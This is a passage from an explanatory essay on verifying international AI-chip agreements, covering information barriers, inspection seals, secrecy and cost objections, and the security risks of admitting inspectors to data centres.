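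No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm the dismantling of warheads. Inspectors under the New START treaty used radiation detectors, but for the easier job of confirming that objects were not nuclear. This makes a quick agreement on AI chips seem less likely, because the nuclear instruments were far simpler and engineers had decades to work on them. But some of the delay was political, so it doesn't prove that the technical problem is unsolvable. Petrie and Aarne think data centres could adopt the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear materials, although they note that people can apparently defeat some older seals.

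### Secrecy, cost and the danger of letting inspectors in

Companies and governments have good reasons to refuse inspections. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a data centre's location or capacity could reveal other strategic information. Someone inspecting firmware and chips would see much more, including network layouts, lists of unfixed flaws and perhaps the vendor's design files.

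A hardware inspector does not need access to the model. The operator could erase the weights and training data from a machine before handing it over, as long as the inspector chose the machine and watched the process. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows similar limits, letting a site cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during a challenge inspection. But an AI operator could not switch everything off, because some checks work only on a running machine.

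Protecting the vendor's secrets is harder, since an evaluator cannot compare a chip with a layout file that nobody will share. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that two parties could agree on a program, run it on protected hardware with private data from each side, and see only the final result. It concedes that this protection would probably not hold against every state. The approach is also circular, because both parties would first need a computer they trusted. The board also suggests a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. This could provide that computer but would not show what was happening in the parties' own clusters.

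Cost looks like a weaker objection for a large operator. Destroying 299 accelerators would remove about 0.07% of those at Colossus 2. For flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would normally tolerate an extra 1% to 2% on the price of a data centre, 5% if regulators required it and perhaps 20% with strong political support. Microscope time and specialists are the scarcer resources. Aarne also expects some commercial return, because a developer that could continuously prove it met its security requirements would win customers' trust more easily. That return may pay for attestation, but customers are unlikely to demand chip dissection.

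The most serious objection is that inspectors could make a cluster less secure. A laboratory that held the source code of seven or more suppliers, along with a list of their unfixed flaws, would be an attractive target for spies. Inspectors with access to BMCs could also install something harmful, either on purpose or because someone had compromised their equipment. The SL5 draft allows only people with the highest internal clearance to enter sensitive areas unescorted, and even they must work in pairs. Those rules are meant to keep out people such as inspectors from a rival state.

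Operators can reduce the risk by escorting inspectors, examining their tools, and permanently removing a machine from the cluster before it is tested. HCSEC's record also offers some reassurance. For years its security-vetted staff held nearly all the code that Huawei released to them, and the Oversight Board's reports record no leak. But Britain could vet those staff and prosecute them for misusing what they learned. Neither is possible in the same way with a foreign government's inspectors, so the operator would have to rely mainly on limiting what they could touch.
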